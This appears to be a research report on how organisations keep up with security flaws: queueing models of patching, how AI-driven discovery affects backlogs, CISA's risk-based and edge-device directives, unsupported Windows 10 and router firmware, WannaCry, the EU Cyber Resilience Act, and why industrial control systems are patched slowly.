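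Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, tested whether real patching behaves like a queue by fitting a queueing model to public records of open-source bugs and to the security tickets of a global logistics company. Using only the dates when problems arrived and were closed, they estimated how many people were working on them with 91 to 96% accuracy. Limited staff seem to explain how real backlogs rise and fall. The data did not include attacks, so the study can't show how much harm a longer queue causes.

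*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) adds AI and attackers to the queue model. The backlog stays under control only while real flaws arrive, on average, more slowly than they can be fixed. For a given stock of hidden flaws, the largest factor by which discovery can safely speed up is the capacity to fix flaws divided by the current arrival rate. In the example above, that is 100 ÷ 90, so searching about 11% faster uses up all the spare capacity.

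Faghani also distinguishes between a temporary surge in discoveries and a permanent rise. Old software contains many undiscovered flaws, and a faster search uses them up. Discoveries then fall back to the rate at which new code and new settings introduce flaws. The surge in patches could therefore pass, but a company could have a backlog for years before it does.

Faghani then simulated 260 connected systems and compared defences with flaw discovery running at eight times its normal speed. Doubling the capacity to fix flaws produced a final risk score of 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems by 60%, to make it harder for intruders to spread, gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. Faster patching therefore worked better than separating systems in this network, which has a few central hubs, although the paper's summary says separation can work better in such networks. Faghani chose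 the inputs without fitting them to a real company, so neither the size of these effects nor their ranking should guide a budget.

Cosandal and colleagues asked how many successful attacks a flaw attracts before somebody fixes it. In their main model, attackers draw in more attackers, as happens when an exploit circulates. The expected number of attacks stays finite only if this growth is slower than two other rates:

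- the rate at which defenders discover flaws;
- their spare patching capacity, meaning capacity minus arrivals.

The slower of discovery and spare capacity sets the limit. A numerical example starts with attackers growing at 0.15, discovery at 0.25 and spare capacity at 0.20, which gives an average of 34 attacks per flaw. Doubling the AI-driven rates for both sides leaves the defenders worse off. Spare capacity rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but attackers' growth rises to 0.55, just above discovery, and the expected number of attacks becomes infinite.

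The infinite figure is an average, which a few very long-lived flaws push up without limit. It also depends on the assumption that the number of attackers can keep growing for as long as a flaw is open. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest and the average stays finite. The model also assumes that staff fix flaws in the order they find them, whereas sensible teams fix the dangerous ones first.

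The two models differ on whether faster discovery helps, mostly because they cover different periods. In Faghani's simulation, faster discovery overloads the people who have to fix the flaws. In Cosandal and colleagues' model, it shortens the life of each flaw. Their model describes the long run, when the old stock of flaws is gone and new ones join the queue only as fast as developers create them. Faghani's simulation better describes 2026, when AI is still working through decades of old code.

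### The reply that few flaws matter

Most flaws never lead to an attack, so a growing backlog might be harmless if teams fix the right ones. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November and that, by VulnCheck's count, the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. Qualys counts more narrowly, including only flaws that attackers have used, that can be exploited remotely and that have a working public demonstration. It found 357 among the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, or 0.74%.

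A team that fixed flaws at random would spend about 98% of its time on ones that attackers ignore, which is a strong argument against trying to patch everything at once. Much of what AI finds also has little value to an attacker, as curl's maintainers discovered.

But if the exploited share stays at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. That share gives roughly 670 exploited flaws for 2025, and would give 1,400 if the total reached 100,000. Qualys' narrower count rose from 131 in 2022 to 357 in 2025, faster than the total. Organisations have also struggled to patch short lists. CyberScoop reports that the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11, and the overall rate of full repair was 26%. Each flaw may be present on thousands of machines, so even 16 can take a lot of work to patch.

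Teams also have to know which 1.4% to fix. The KEV catalog lists a flaw only after attackers have used it. Many teams relied on the National Vulnerability Database for earlier warning, where NIST added severity scores and the names of affected products to each record. According to Eclypsium, NIST announced in April 2026 that it would stop doing this for most flaws, after submissions rose 263% in five years.

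### Deadlines according to risk

The US government has adopted the selective approach for its own computers. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the directive to AI, which is increasing the number of known flaws and leaving less time to fix them.

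The directive has agencies ask four questions about each flaw, which ExecutiveGov summarises:

1. Is the affected system exposed to the public?
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
3. Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
4. How much control would a successful attacker gain?

Depending on the answers, the agency has three, 14 or 60 days to install the fix, or can wait for the next upgrade. The deadline is short for a known-exploited flaw that lets a program take over an internet-facing server. A flaw nobody has exploited can wait if it is on an internal machine and would reveal very little.

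The directive replaces two older ones, including the 2021 directive that set deadlines for fixing KEV flaws. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress under the 2021 directive but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. The new directive binds only federal civilian agencies, although AFCEA reports that CISA strongly encouraged critical infrastructure operators to follow it.

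At their 2025 patching speed, businesses would often miss these deadlines. 68% of copies were still open seven days after CISA's listing, so even more would have missed a three-day deadline. At least 35% would have missed a 14-day deadline, and at least 21% a 60-day one. Agencies may do better, since the older directive gave them years of practice. Even a three-day deadline is too long to stop an attack like the one on PaperCut.

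The approach also depends on attackers exploiting only a small share of flaws. Suppose the number of recorded flaws doubles from its 2025 level, as it did in 2026, and AI makes exploits easy enough to develop that attackers use 5% of the flaws instead of 1.4%. Attackers would then exploit about seven times as many flaws. If the median organisation's list grew in proportion, it would have about 114 urgent flaws a year instead of 16, or more than two a week. VulnCheck's figures up to November show no such jump, but they include only detected attacks.

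As AI models get better at running whole attacks, the answer to the third question changes from no to yes for more flaws, which moves more of them to the short deadlines. The second question helps less if the first wave of attacks is over within hours, before CISA can list the flaw. AI weakens the first of the four questions least, because whether a machine is on the public internet does not depend on how capable AI is. An agency can answer that question before anyone finds a flaw, and if the answer is yes, the agency can often take the machine off the internet without waiting for a patch.

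## Counting unsupported software and devices, and how fast they can be replaced

Deadlines for installing patches help only while someone still makes the patches. Nobody has a full count of systems past their end of support, so an estimate has to start from partial counts of old systems and exclude those that still receive extended updates or that their owners could upgrade. Windows 10 is the only large case with enough data to attempt this, though one important number is missing.

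### What governments have counted

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has twice listed the government's most critical legacy systems. The 2025 list has 11 systems, aged 23 to 60 years. According to MeriTalk, eight use outdated programming languages, seven have known vulnerabilities, and only four have hardware or software that the maker no longer supports. A legacy system is old and hard to maintain, but its maker may still support it.

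GAO's list is a selection, so it can't be used as a total. For the first list, in 2019, GAO picked ten of the 65 systems it had analysed (FedScoop, *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems*). Agencies may not know the total themselves. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would make each agency list every legacy system it uses, according to the consultancy CGI (2026).

The UK has tried to count all of its central government systems. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) counts at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. Departments rated 63 of them red, meaning serious problems were both likely and harmful, and had no fully funded plan to deal with 120 of the 228. Departments reported these figures themselves, and the audit does not cover local government, private companies or systems classified as secret. The government left legacy systems out of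 its main security reviews because many of the recommended protections would not apply to them. As a result, it does not know how many departments have isolated their legacy systems from the rest of the network.

Later UK figures are hard to compare with these. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* reports that by January 2025 the government had assessed 319 systems and rated nearly a quarter red. That is more red systems than in March 2024 but a smaller share, and fuller reporting may explain the increase. In a February 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), a minister said that 28% of all public sector systems are legacy. This is a different measure from the share of the 228 legacy systems that had a red rating, which was also 28%.

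There is no good measure of progress either. According to Parallel Parliament, another minister told the House of Lords in April 2026 that the government had suspended this reporting in 2025 because it burdened departments. The government asked Parliament to keep the existing data confidential. Beyond the Vote (2026) notes that the scores measure how bad a system's condition is, not how much depends on it. GDS, the government's digital service, promised a new counting method for autumn 2026.

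### Windows 10, one year on

Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Three recent sources give estimates of how many PCs still use it. *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026), a Dutch trade article, cites web traffic data from Statcounter. Windows Latest (2026) quotes HP's chief financial officer. Libeer (2026), in *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11*, uses data from Lansweeper, a company whose software lists the devices on a business's network.

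| Estimate | Windows 10 share | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statcounter, September 2026 | 27.8% | Web traffic from Windows desktops worldwide | PCs that nobody uses to browse, including many in factories |
| HP, May 2026 | About 30% | HP computers in use | Other makers' computers |
| Lansweeper, mid-2026 | 16.9% | Windows devices on its customers' networks | Most homes, and businesses without such software |

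According to Windows Latest, Microsoft puts the number of active Windows PCs at 1.6 billion. Applying the lowest and highest estimates of Windows 10's share to that total gives roughly 270 to 480 million PCs. This range is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because neither share comes from a sample of all PCs.

Many of these computers can still get fixes. Microsoft sells Extended Security Updates (ESU) to businesses and offers them free to many home users. Slashdot's *Windows 10 Still Being Used, Often Unpatched and Insecure* cites Lansweeper's finding that 14% of Windows 10 devices had installed these updates. Windows Latest took the figure to mean 14% of all PCs, and concluded that about 2% of PCs were running Windows 10 without the updates. The Dutch article, like Slashdot, gives the figure as a share of Windows 10 devices, which would put that share of PCs at about 14.5% instead.

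Out of every 1,000 Windows devices in Lansweeper's data:

- 187 run a version past its normal end of support, 169 of them Windows 10 and 18 something older, such as Windows 7 or XP;
- about 145 run Windows 10 and have not received extended updates;
- about five run Windows 10 on hardware that does not meet the requirements for Windows 11.

The 145 include some devices with special long-term editions of Windows 10, which Microsoft supports for longer. Most of the others have hardware that can run Windows 11. But a PC attached to a laboratory instrument or a production line often can't be upgraded until the equipment's maker approves Windows 11, and some makers charge heavily for approval or never give it. Lansweeper's figures don't show how many PCs are waiting for approval. The number that owners can't upgrade is therefore between five and 145 per 1,000, and is probably higher in healthcare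 and manufacturing, where Windows 10 runs on 23% and 18% of devices.

Libeer also warns that 40.9% of Windows devices are unsupported or will be within six months. She links the increase to the end of free consumer updates, but those run until October 2027, more than a year after she wrote. The figure probably includes older releases of Windows 11, which owners can update for free, so it should not be used to estimate how many systems have no fix.

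### Routers, firewalls and the old code inside them

Routers and firewalls, known as edge devices, matter more than their number suggests because they sit between an organisation's network and the internet. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), written with the FBI and the UK's NCSC, warns that hackers working for governments use unsupported edge devices to get into networks whose other computers are modern and supported. It doesn't give the number of unsupported devices in use, and there seems to be no official count for the US or the UK.

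A count based on end-of-support dates would also miss old components inside products that their makers still support. In 2020, Germany's Fraunhofer FKIE institute examined the latest firmware for 127 home routers. More than a third used Linux kernel 2.6.36 or older, and version 2.6.36 had received its last security update in 2011. In 2024, the security companies Forescout and Finite State examined five routers made for industrial and similar uses. The average open-source component in their current firmware was about five and a half years old and more than four years behind the newest release.

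Routers contain old components because a chip supplier typically gives the router maker a package of drivers and other software built around one version of the kernel. Moving to a newer kernel means adapting and testing the whole package again, which the supplier has little reason to pay for once it is selling the next chip. A new, fully supported router can therefore depend on code that its original developers abandoned years ago.

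Studies like these can overstate the danger, because a maker can copy a single fix into an old component without changing its version number. Some of the old code may also be inactive. Even so, a buyer who checks only the end-of-support date learns whether the maker promises patches, but not whether anyone still fixes the components.

### WannaCry and the unpatched majority

The 2017 WannaCry attack is a good test of whether unsupported systems are to blame when an attack spreads widely, because it could attack both unsupported computers and supported ones whose owners had not patched them. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file, and it encrypted each victim's data for ransom.

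Microsoft had fixed the flaw in supported versions of Windows on 14 March. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the US National Security Agency's exploit for the flaw. WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the exploit. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014. It later prepared an XP patch for customers who paid for special support, but released it to everyone else only after the WannaCry worm had started to spread.

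XP nevertheless accounted for very little of the damage. The security company Kaspersky reported that about 98% of the infected computers it could see ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and that the number running XP was insignificant. In England, the worm disrupted at least 81 of 236 National Health Service trusts. The National Audit Office investigated that year and found that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7 without the patch, which their owners had had almost two months to install.

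XP users were partly lucky. When the security company Kryptos Logic tried the worm on XP, the computers tended to crash before it could infect them. In early 2018 a researcher, Sean Dillon, adapted related exploits from the same leak to work on every version of Windows since 2000. Attackers with capable AI models could probably adapt exploits like this much faster today. In 2017, delays in installing available patches did far more harm than the lack of patches for XP, but a better-written worm would have infected XP too.

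### Four ways to keep an old product going

Owners who can't replace a product straight away have a few stopgaps. The ESU prices in the table come from the Dutch article and Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*.

| Stopgap | Cost to the owner | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Extended support from the maker | Windows 10 in a business: $61 per device in the first year, then $122, then $244. At home: free or $30 | Ends in October 2028 for businesses and October 2027 for homes |
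| Emergency patch for a dead product | Free | The maker decides whether and when to release one |
| Patches from another company | About €25 a year per PC for the service 0patch, at its 2024 price | Selected flaws in popular products |
| Release of the source code | Free, apart from the work | Somebody has to maintain the code and be able to install it |

Extended support is the most dependable because the patches come from people who know the code. Three years of Microsoft's extended support cost a business $427 per PC, and a business that joins late must also pay for the years it missed. That is cheap for a PC attached to an expensive scanner, but not for a small firm with hundreds of old PCs. The updates cover only flaws that Microsoft rates critical or important. The free consumer offer excludes centrally managed business PCs and PCs in kiosk mode, which locks a computer to one task.

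The date when updates stop can move. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* reports that Microsoft added a year to the consumer offer by editing a support page, with no announcement. According to Microsoft's *Extended Security Updates (ESU) available for Windows 10 Enterprise LTSB 2016* (2026), the company has also started selling updates for a long-term edition from 2016 whose support ended on 13 October 2026. But a business can't plan on such extensions, and the doubling price is meant to make it stop using the old software.

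Emergency patches are rarer. Microsoft released another for XP in May 2019, this time before any known attack, to fix a flaw called BlueKeep that could have allowed another attack like WannaCry. A maker is likely to release one only for a flaw that threatens a very large number of computers. Owners of an obscure controller can't expect an emergency patch, especially if its maker has closed and can no longer produce one.

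0patch, run by the Slovenian company ACROS Security, changes a few instructions of a program while it is running in memory. The owner usually does not have to restart anything, which would suit a factory. The company has promised to cover Windows 10 until at least October 2030. It patches only the flaws it considers most dangerous, and a factory that uses it may lose the equipment maker's support. AI models that can read binaries should make such patches cheaper to write, but most of the AI patches in 1Password's test failed to remove the flaw cleanly, even though the models had the source code.

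Releasing source code can keep a product going for decades if enough people care about it. Linksys published the code for its WRT54G home router in 2003 to comply with the open-source licences it had relied on. Volunteers used it to create OpenWrt, a system that now runs on many makers' routers. Most industrial products have too few users to sustain such a project. Many devices also accept only firmware digitally signed by the maker, so the code is of little use unless the maker provides a way to install it.

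### Orders to replace: BOD 26-02

The US government has ordered its civilian agencies to get rid of unsupported edge devices. In 2025, during an attack campaign, CISA had told them to disconnect Cisco firewalls that were past their end of support. Binding Operational Directive 26-02, issued on 5 February 2026, extends this to edge devices of every make, including routers, switches and wireless access points. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sets out the steps:

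| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Move unsupported software to a supported version, if one exists and the update would not hinder a critical function |
| 3 months (5 May 2026) | Report which devices on CISA's list of unsupported products they have |
| 12 months (5 February 2027) | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by then, and extend the inventory to unsupported devices that are not on the list |
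| 18 months (5 August 2027) | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 24 months (5 February 2028) | Have a continuous process for finding devices close to their end of support and removing them in time |

The directive does not apply to operational technology, military and other non-civilian systems, or cloud services bought through the government's FedRAMP programme. An agency could therefore comply fully and still use unsupported controllers to run the heating in its buildings.

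It is too early to say whether the order works. By early December 2026, only the immediate step and the three-month inventory had come due, and no compliance figures seem to be public. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* notes that CISA can't fine an agency for missing a deadline, although it and the White House budget office track progress. Public evidence of removals is unlikely before February 2027.

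### Duties on makers: the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that make hardware or software that can connect to a network or another device, with some exceptions such as medical devices, which have their own law. From 11 December 2027, covered products sold in the EU must meet basic security requirements, and their makers must fix flaws throughout a stated support period.

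That period must be at least five years unless people will normally use the product for less time. The maker must base the period on how long buyers can reasonably expect to use the product, and the law's preamble gives industrial control systems as an example of products that often stay in use much longer than five years. The preamble also suggests, but does not require, that makers consider releasing the source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company willing to take over the fixes.

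A separate duty to report attacks started on 11 September 2026. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of its products, it must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The maker must also tell affected users.

The law's reporting duty covers equipment already sold, but its duty to provide fixes does not, unless somebody substantially modifies the product after 11 December 2027. The owner of a controller bought in 2020 may therefore hear from the maker that attackers are using a flaw in it, but never receive a patch. Identical spare parts are also exempt, which lets a plant keep old equipment running but keeps the old design in use.

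The date applies to each unit sold, so a controller designed in 2015 must meet the new requirements if the maker first supplies that unit in 2028. Makers should therefore not be able to keep selling old designs unchanged for many more years.

### How fast a fleet turns over

Better new products help only as owners buy them. Suppose every device lasts *L* years and the ages in a fleet are evenly spread, so owners replace 1/*L* of it each year. If every new device is secure from today on, the share of old devices left after *t* years is 1 − *t*/*L*, which reaches zero at *t* = *L*.

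| Service life | Old devices left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 years | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 20 years | 75% | 50% | 25% |

NIST gives 10 to 15 years as the typical lifetime of operational technology. At that rate, between half and two-thirds of the old equipment would still be in place after five years. For equipment that lasts 20 years, the share would be 75%. The EU's requirements for new equipment apply in full only from December 2027, so 75% of the 20-year equipment there would still predate them at the end of 2032.

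The formula assumes that every new device is sound. If only half of them are, the unsound share of a fleet with a 20-year service life is 1 − 0.5 × 5/20, or 87.5%, after five years. Owners who keep equipment past its planned life also slow replacement. An order like BOD 26-02 speeds it up by making owners replace devices before they wear out, but early replacement needs funding.

The US government's record gives a rough idea of how hard it is to replace large systems. Of the ten critical systems that GAO listed in 2019, agencies had finished modernising three by July 2025. At that rate, all ten would take about 20 years, even though they were supposed to have priority. FedScoop reports that the health department expected to need another decade for its system and that the Department of Homeland Security had set no date. Money is one obstacle. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) shows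 that a central fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025, an average of some $15 million each, and that 11 of them had so far saved a total of $13.5 million.

Replacing old equipment also doesn't end the problem if support is shorter than service life. In a fleet with evenly spread ages, the share still in support is the support period divided by the service life. If controllers ran for 20 years but had five years of support, 75% of them would be unsupported at any time, even after all of today's equipment had been replaced. Makers would have to offer 15 years of support to bring that down to 25%.

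## Establishing how often industrial control systems are patched

An available fix can go uninstalled for a year, even on a controller that its manufacturer still supports, because installing it in a running plant takes much more than downloading it. Little is known about how often plants install fixes. The best measurements come from devices visible on the public internet, which most industrial equipment is not.

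### Patching one controller

Take a controller that runs the pumps in a chemical plant. Pauna and Moulinos (2013), in *Window of exposure… a real problem for SCADA systems?*, describe the patching process for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They deal with the control-room computers that supervise a plant and note that controllers in the field are harder to patch. The paper is old, but the NIST handbook of 2023 describes much the same testing, scheduling and revalidation. For the pump controller, the work would go roughly like this:

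1. The maker publishes a notice. An owner without a service contract often doesn't know that a flaw or a patch exists.

2. An engineer checks whether the notice applies to the exact model and version. Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1400 controller, for example, comes in series A, B and C, which have different flaws. This takes minutes with an accurate inventory, but without one somebody may have to open every cabinet.

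3. Engineers test the patch on a spare controller, which takes days or even weeks. The maker has already tested it, but on a typical installation that may differ from this one. The new version may also need more memory than an old device has.

4. Safety staff review the change. If the system has a safety certificate, the certifier may have to issue it again for the new software, and the plant has little control over how long that takes.

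5. The team prepares to reverse the update by saving the old firmware, the control program and the settings. Some controllers have too little memory to go back to an earlier version, so the plant may need a second unit ready to swap in.

6. The plant waits for a planned shutdown. Makers told ENISA that patches typically go in every six months to a year. If two controllers share the job, engineers can patch the idle one, switch over to it and then patch the other without stopping the pumps.

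7. A technician installs the patch. The installation itself may be short, but a remote pumping station may have a line too slow to carry the file, and the owner can lose the warranty by doing the work without the maker's agreement.

8. Operators return the controller to service. They check that its readings and commands are correct, keep extra staff on hand in case something fails, and record the new version so that the next check is accurate.

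Most of the delay comes from waiting for the shutdown. If a plant shuts down every six months and flaws become public at random times, the average wait for the next shutdown is three months. With one shutdown a year, the average wait is six months. If a fix needs three weeks of testing and is released two weeks before the yearly shutdown, the plant will miss that shutdown and install the fix at the next one, more than a year after its release.

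An owner could skip some steps, but a patch that changes how a controller behaves can stop the process or make it unsafe. Pauna and Moulinos cite a finding by ICS-CERT, a US government team, that 60% of the patches it saw for control products in 2011 failed to fix the reported flaw. Makers may well do better now, but an owner who once halted production for a patch that didn't work has reason to be careful.

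### What scans of the internet have found

Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices on the public internet. Fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. Owners of ordinary business computers patch faster. In the Qualys records, they had fixed about 65% of instances of a flaw 28 days after CISA listed it. The comparison is rough because the Qualys figure covers only flaws already under attack, which owners have more reason to fix.

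In *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) took a more recent snapshot instead of following devices over time. They used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 68,243 devices that communicate over any of 15 industrial protocols. About 1,200 were MicroLogix 1400 controllers whose firmware had a flaw that could let an attacker run code on them. The flaw had been disclosed in January 2018, more than seven years earlier. About half of the Siemens controllers were unpatched, although owners seemed to update these more regularly.

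Rodda and Mavroudis conclude that most owners of the affected MicroLogix controllers failed to patch. The scan can't establish that, because it shows which controllers were still vulnerable in 2025, but not how many were vulnerable in 2018. An owner who took a controller off the internet after reading the notice would not appear in the scan. Rockwell, the maker, also bears some responsibility. When Rodda and Mavroudis wrote, it still offered a later MicroLogix version, 21.06, for download, even though that version has a flaw the company had fixed in July 2021.

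For most of the devices, a scan does not show whether they are patched. Only about a fifth of those using Modbus, the most common protocol in the scan, returned identifying information when queried, and nearly all of those responses lacked a firmware version. Some of the 68,243 devices are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Shodan labels the honeypots it recognises but can miss those that closely imitate a real controller.

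Exposed devices may be patched more or less often than those inside plants. An owner who leaves a controller on the open internet may be a small business with no security staff, and probably patches less than a large refinery. But the refinery may have put its controllers behind several barriers and see less need to patch them. A remote device can also be easier to update than one in the middle of a continuous process. So neither the 30% nor the half should stand in for the patching rate of industry as a whole.

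### What plants report about themselves

Evidence from inside plants is more limited. *Industrial Systems Suffer From Poor Patching, Bad Password Practices* (Loeb, 2018) describes a study in which the security company CyberX examined data from 850 production networks between September 2017 and September 2018. The study found a great deal of outdated software in these networks too, so the problem extends beyond devices on the internet.

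Newer figures are self-reported in surveys. TXOne's *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026) surveyed 200 executives responsible for industrial security. In TXOne's *From Visibility to Action*, 90% of them said their organisations patch frequently or very frequently, but only 24% said the updates reach more than 90% of their equipment. A company can patch frequently and still miss much of its equipment if it updates its Windows computers every month but rarely updates its controllers.

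A survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, had less favourable results. Parsons reports in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems* that 34% of respondents apply manufacturer-approved patches on a schedule that engineers have set and tested. This standard is stricter than "frequently", and a plant that doesn't meet it can still patch occasionally. In *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a SANS survey of 330 professionals, Christopher (2025) reports that vulnerability management programmes have moderate coverage at the higher levels of a plant, where the servers and office connections are.

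TXOne sells protection for equipment that owners can't patch, so it benefits from figures that make patching look incomplete. Its respondents had the opposite incentive, since few executives like to report that they neglect updates. The 24% figure probably overstates how many companies patch nearly everything.

### Notices without a usable remedy

Some owners who follow the whole procedure find no patch to install. According to *Launched*, the industrial security company Dragos' summary of its 2026 annual report, 25% of 2025 advisories had no patch and no other remedy. Dragos had to supply its own alternatives for 52%. In several cases, it told a manufacturer that attackers were using a flaw, then waited more than 90 days for a public warning while attacks continued elsewhere.

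Notices can also give the wrong severity scores, which owners use to decide which flaws justify a shutdown. Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management* reports that 15% of flaws had the wrong score. The company's press release gives 25% for what seems to be the same measure, although it may cover a different set of flaws.

A plant that can't patch until its next shutdown needs advice from the vendor on how to reduce the risk in the meantime. For *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025), eight analysts looked for such advice in vendors' security notices for nearly 1,400 vulnerabilities, the entire Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog at the time.

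| What the maker offered besides a patch | Share of KEV flaws |
|---|---|
| Specific steps that a plant could carry out | 13.4% |
| General advice only | 5.0% |
| A notice with no alternative to patching | 70.4% |
| No notice at all | 11.3% |

Only two of the flaws were in products classed as industrial control software, but Huff and colleagues estimate that 65% of the catalog could affect industrial sites, because plants also use Windows, web browsers and firewalls. An AI model sorted the products into categories, and the estimate includes any product that could plausibly be in some plant, even if a typical plant doesn't have it. About three-quarters of these flaws can be exploited without any action by a user, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for an operator to open a file.

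The team then tried to fill the gap by using descriptions of each attack to work out what would block it. They came up with 252 remedies for 198 flaws. The most common was dividing the network so that an intruder can't reach the vulnerable machine. The team rated over half of the remedies as highly effective, but did not try them in a working plant.

### Controllers that obey any sender

A fully patched controller may still carry out an intruder's commands if it uses Modbus, a protocol from 1979 whose messages have no place for a password or signature. A typical command names a device, an action, a location in the device's memory and a value. Writing the value 900 to a certain location, for example, might set the speed of a pump. In 2024, malware sent such commands to turn off heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings.

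A patch would not remove these commands, because the control room needs them to run the pump, but it can still be worthwhile. The 2018 MicroLogix flaw could let an attacker run new code on the controller, and that code might do things the protocol does not allow, such as hiding a change from the operators. If a flaw would give an intruder very little beyond what plain commands already allow, the patch is not worth a shutdown.

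The main protocols have secured versions. The one for Modbus sends messages through TLS, the encryption that protects web pages, and each device proves its identity with a digital certificate. EtherNet/IP, a protocol common in Rockwell equipment, has an optional extension called CIP Security that also uses TLS. The controller and every computer that communicates with it must support the secured version, and the plant has to issue the certificates, install them and renew them before they expire. An expired certificate could cut the control room off from a working pump, so operators have reason to hesitate to adopt the secured versions too.

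Older hardware may be unable to run a more secure protocol. Siemens introduced a protocol with encryption and identity checks in 2014, and the S7-1200 received it in firmware version 4.0. The older S7-300 could not run it, so its owners have to buy a new controller to get these protections. Rodda and Mavroudis found that the S7-300 and S7-1200 were the most common Siemens controllers on the internet.

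The checks can have flaws of their own. Version 4.1 of the S7-1200 firmware let attackers get around the identity check, and versions before 4.5 protected passwords poorly. Forescout found that a protocol for Schneider Electric power meters sent login details unencrypted, so anyone listening on the network could copy them. According to Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, some newer devices also come with web and file-transfer servers, which may be vulnerable as well. A plant that replaces its insecure-by-design controllers will therefore have more patching to do, but the patches will at least provide some protection.

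### When waiting is the right decision

Operators who put off a patch argue that installing it will interrupt production and may bring no benefit. According to Parsons, an attacker must get into the control network, find the flaw, obtain or write an exploit, test it and then use it before the flaw does harm. The plant has to weigh the chance of such an attack against lost production and the chance that the update fails.

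The record up to 2025 mostly supports them. Dragos judged that 3% of that year's flaws needed immediate action, 71% could wait for the next maintenance stop or a compensating control, and 27% were not worth fixing. Attackers were using about 4% of the flaws. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) counts more narrowly and finds confirmed exploits for 29 of 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, or 1.3%. Both companies can count only detected attacks, and many plants have little detection equipment.

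These percentages also describe a period when few people had the skill to write an exploit for an obscure controller. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* puts the median time from disclosure to a public exploit in 2025 at 24 days, presumably counting only flaws for which an exploit was published. A plant that waits three months for a shutdown to install a patch would be exposed to such an exploit for more than two months. Cisco's security research group, Talos, reports that AI agents shortened the time further at the end of 2025, though its evidence concerns widely used software, not controllers.

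Suppose an extra shutdown to patch a flaw now costs $200,000, the next planned shutdown is six months away, and an attack through the flaw would cause $10 million of damage. Waiting is cheaper if the chance of such an attack in those six months is below 2%. That chance is the probability that an intruder reaches the controller, multiplied by the probability that an intruder who reaches it has a working exploit and uses it.

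| Chance that an intruder reaches the controller | Expected loss if 10% of intruders have an exploit | Expected loss if all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 4% | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Waiting to patch is the right choice in every row when exploits are scarce, but only for the hardest-to-reach controller when every intruder has one. AI can make exploits plentiful, but the probability that an intruder has one can't exceed 100%, so a plant can keep waiting however good the models become if it keeps the probability of an intruder reaching the controller low enough. The example ignores the possibility that AI also helps intruders get in. It also assumes that intruders need the flaw to do the damage, which is false for a controller that accepts commands from anyone.

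The operators' case is therefore stronger for controllers deep inside a plant than for the computers around them. A group that Dragos calls Azurite quickly adopts published exploits and uses them before owners have patched. It targets engineering workstations, the computers staff use to change a controller's program. Many of these run Windows, and a plant can often patch them without stopping production. Parsons suggests starting with the higher levels, since operators may be able to run the machines from local panels while those are being patched. About 22% of the advisories Dragos reviewed concern systems at the boundary with the office network, where attackers usually get in, so a plant that can't patch everything at once can start there. Another 73% concern equipment deep in the plant.

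### Sorting a plant's equipment

An assessor can place each device in one or more of the four situations by asking all of these questions about it:

| Question | Where to find the answer | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the device act on commands from any sender? | Protocol manual, current settings, a test on a spare | It is insecure by design |
| Has the maker ended support or declined to fix the flaw? | Support dates, or a written reply from the maker | No fix will come |
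| Does installing the fix require a shutdown, a long test or the maker's approval? | Maintenance plan, service contract, safety certificate | The fix has to wait |
| Is a fix out that staff could install today? | The maker's notice, compared with the installed version | The owner has neglected it |

The settings matter as much as the model, because a controller that supports CIP Security gains nothing from it while the feature is off.

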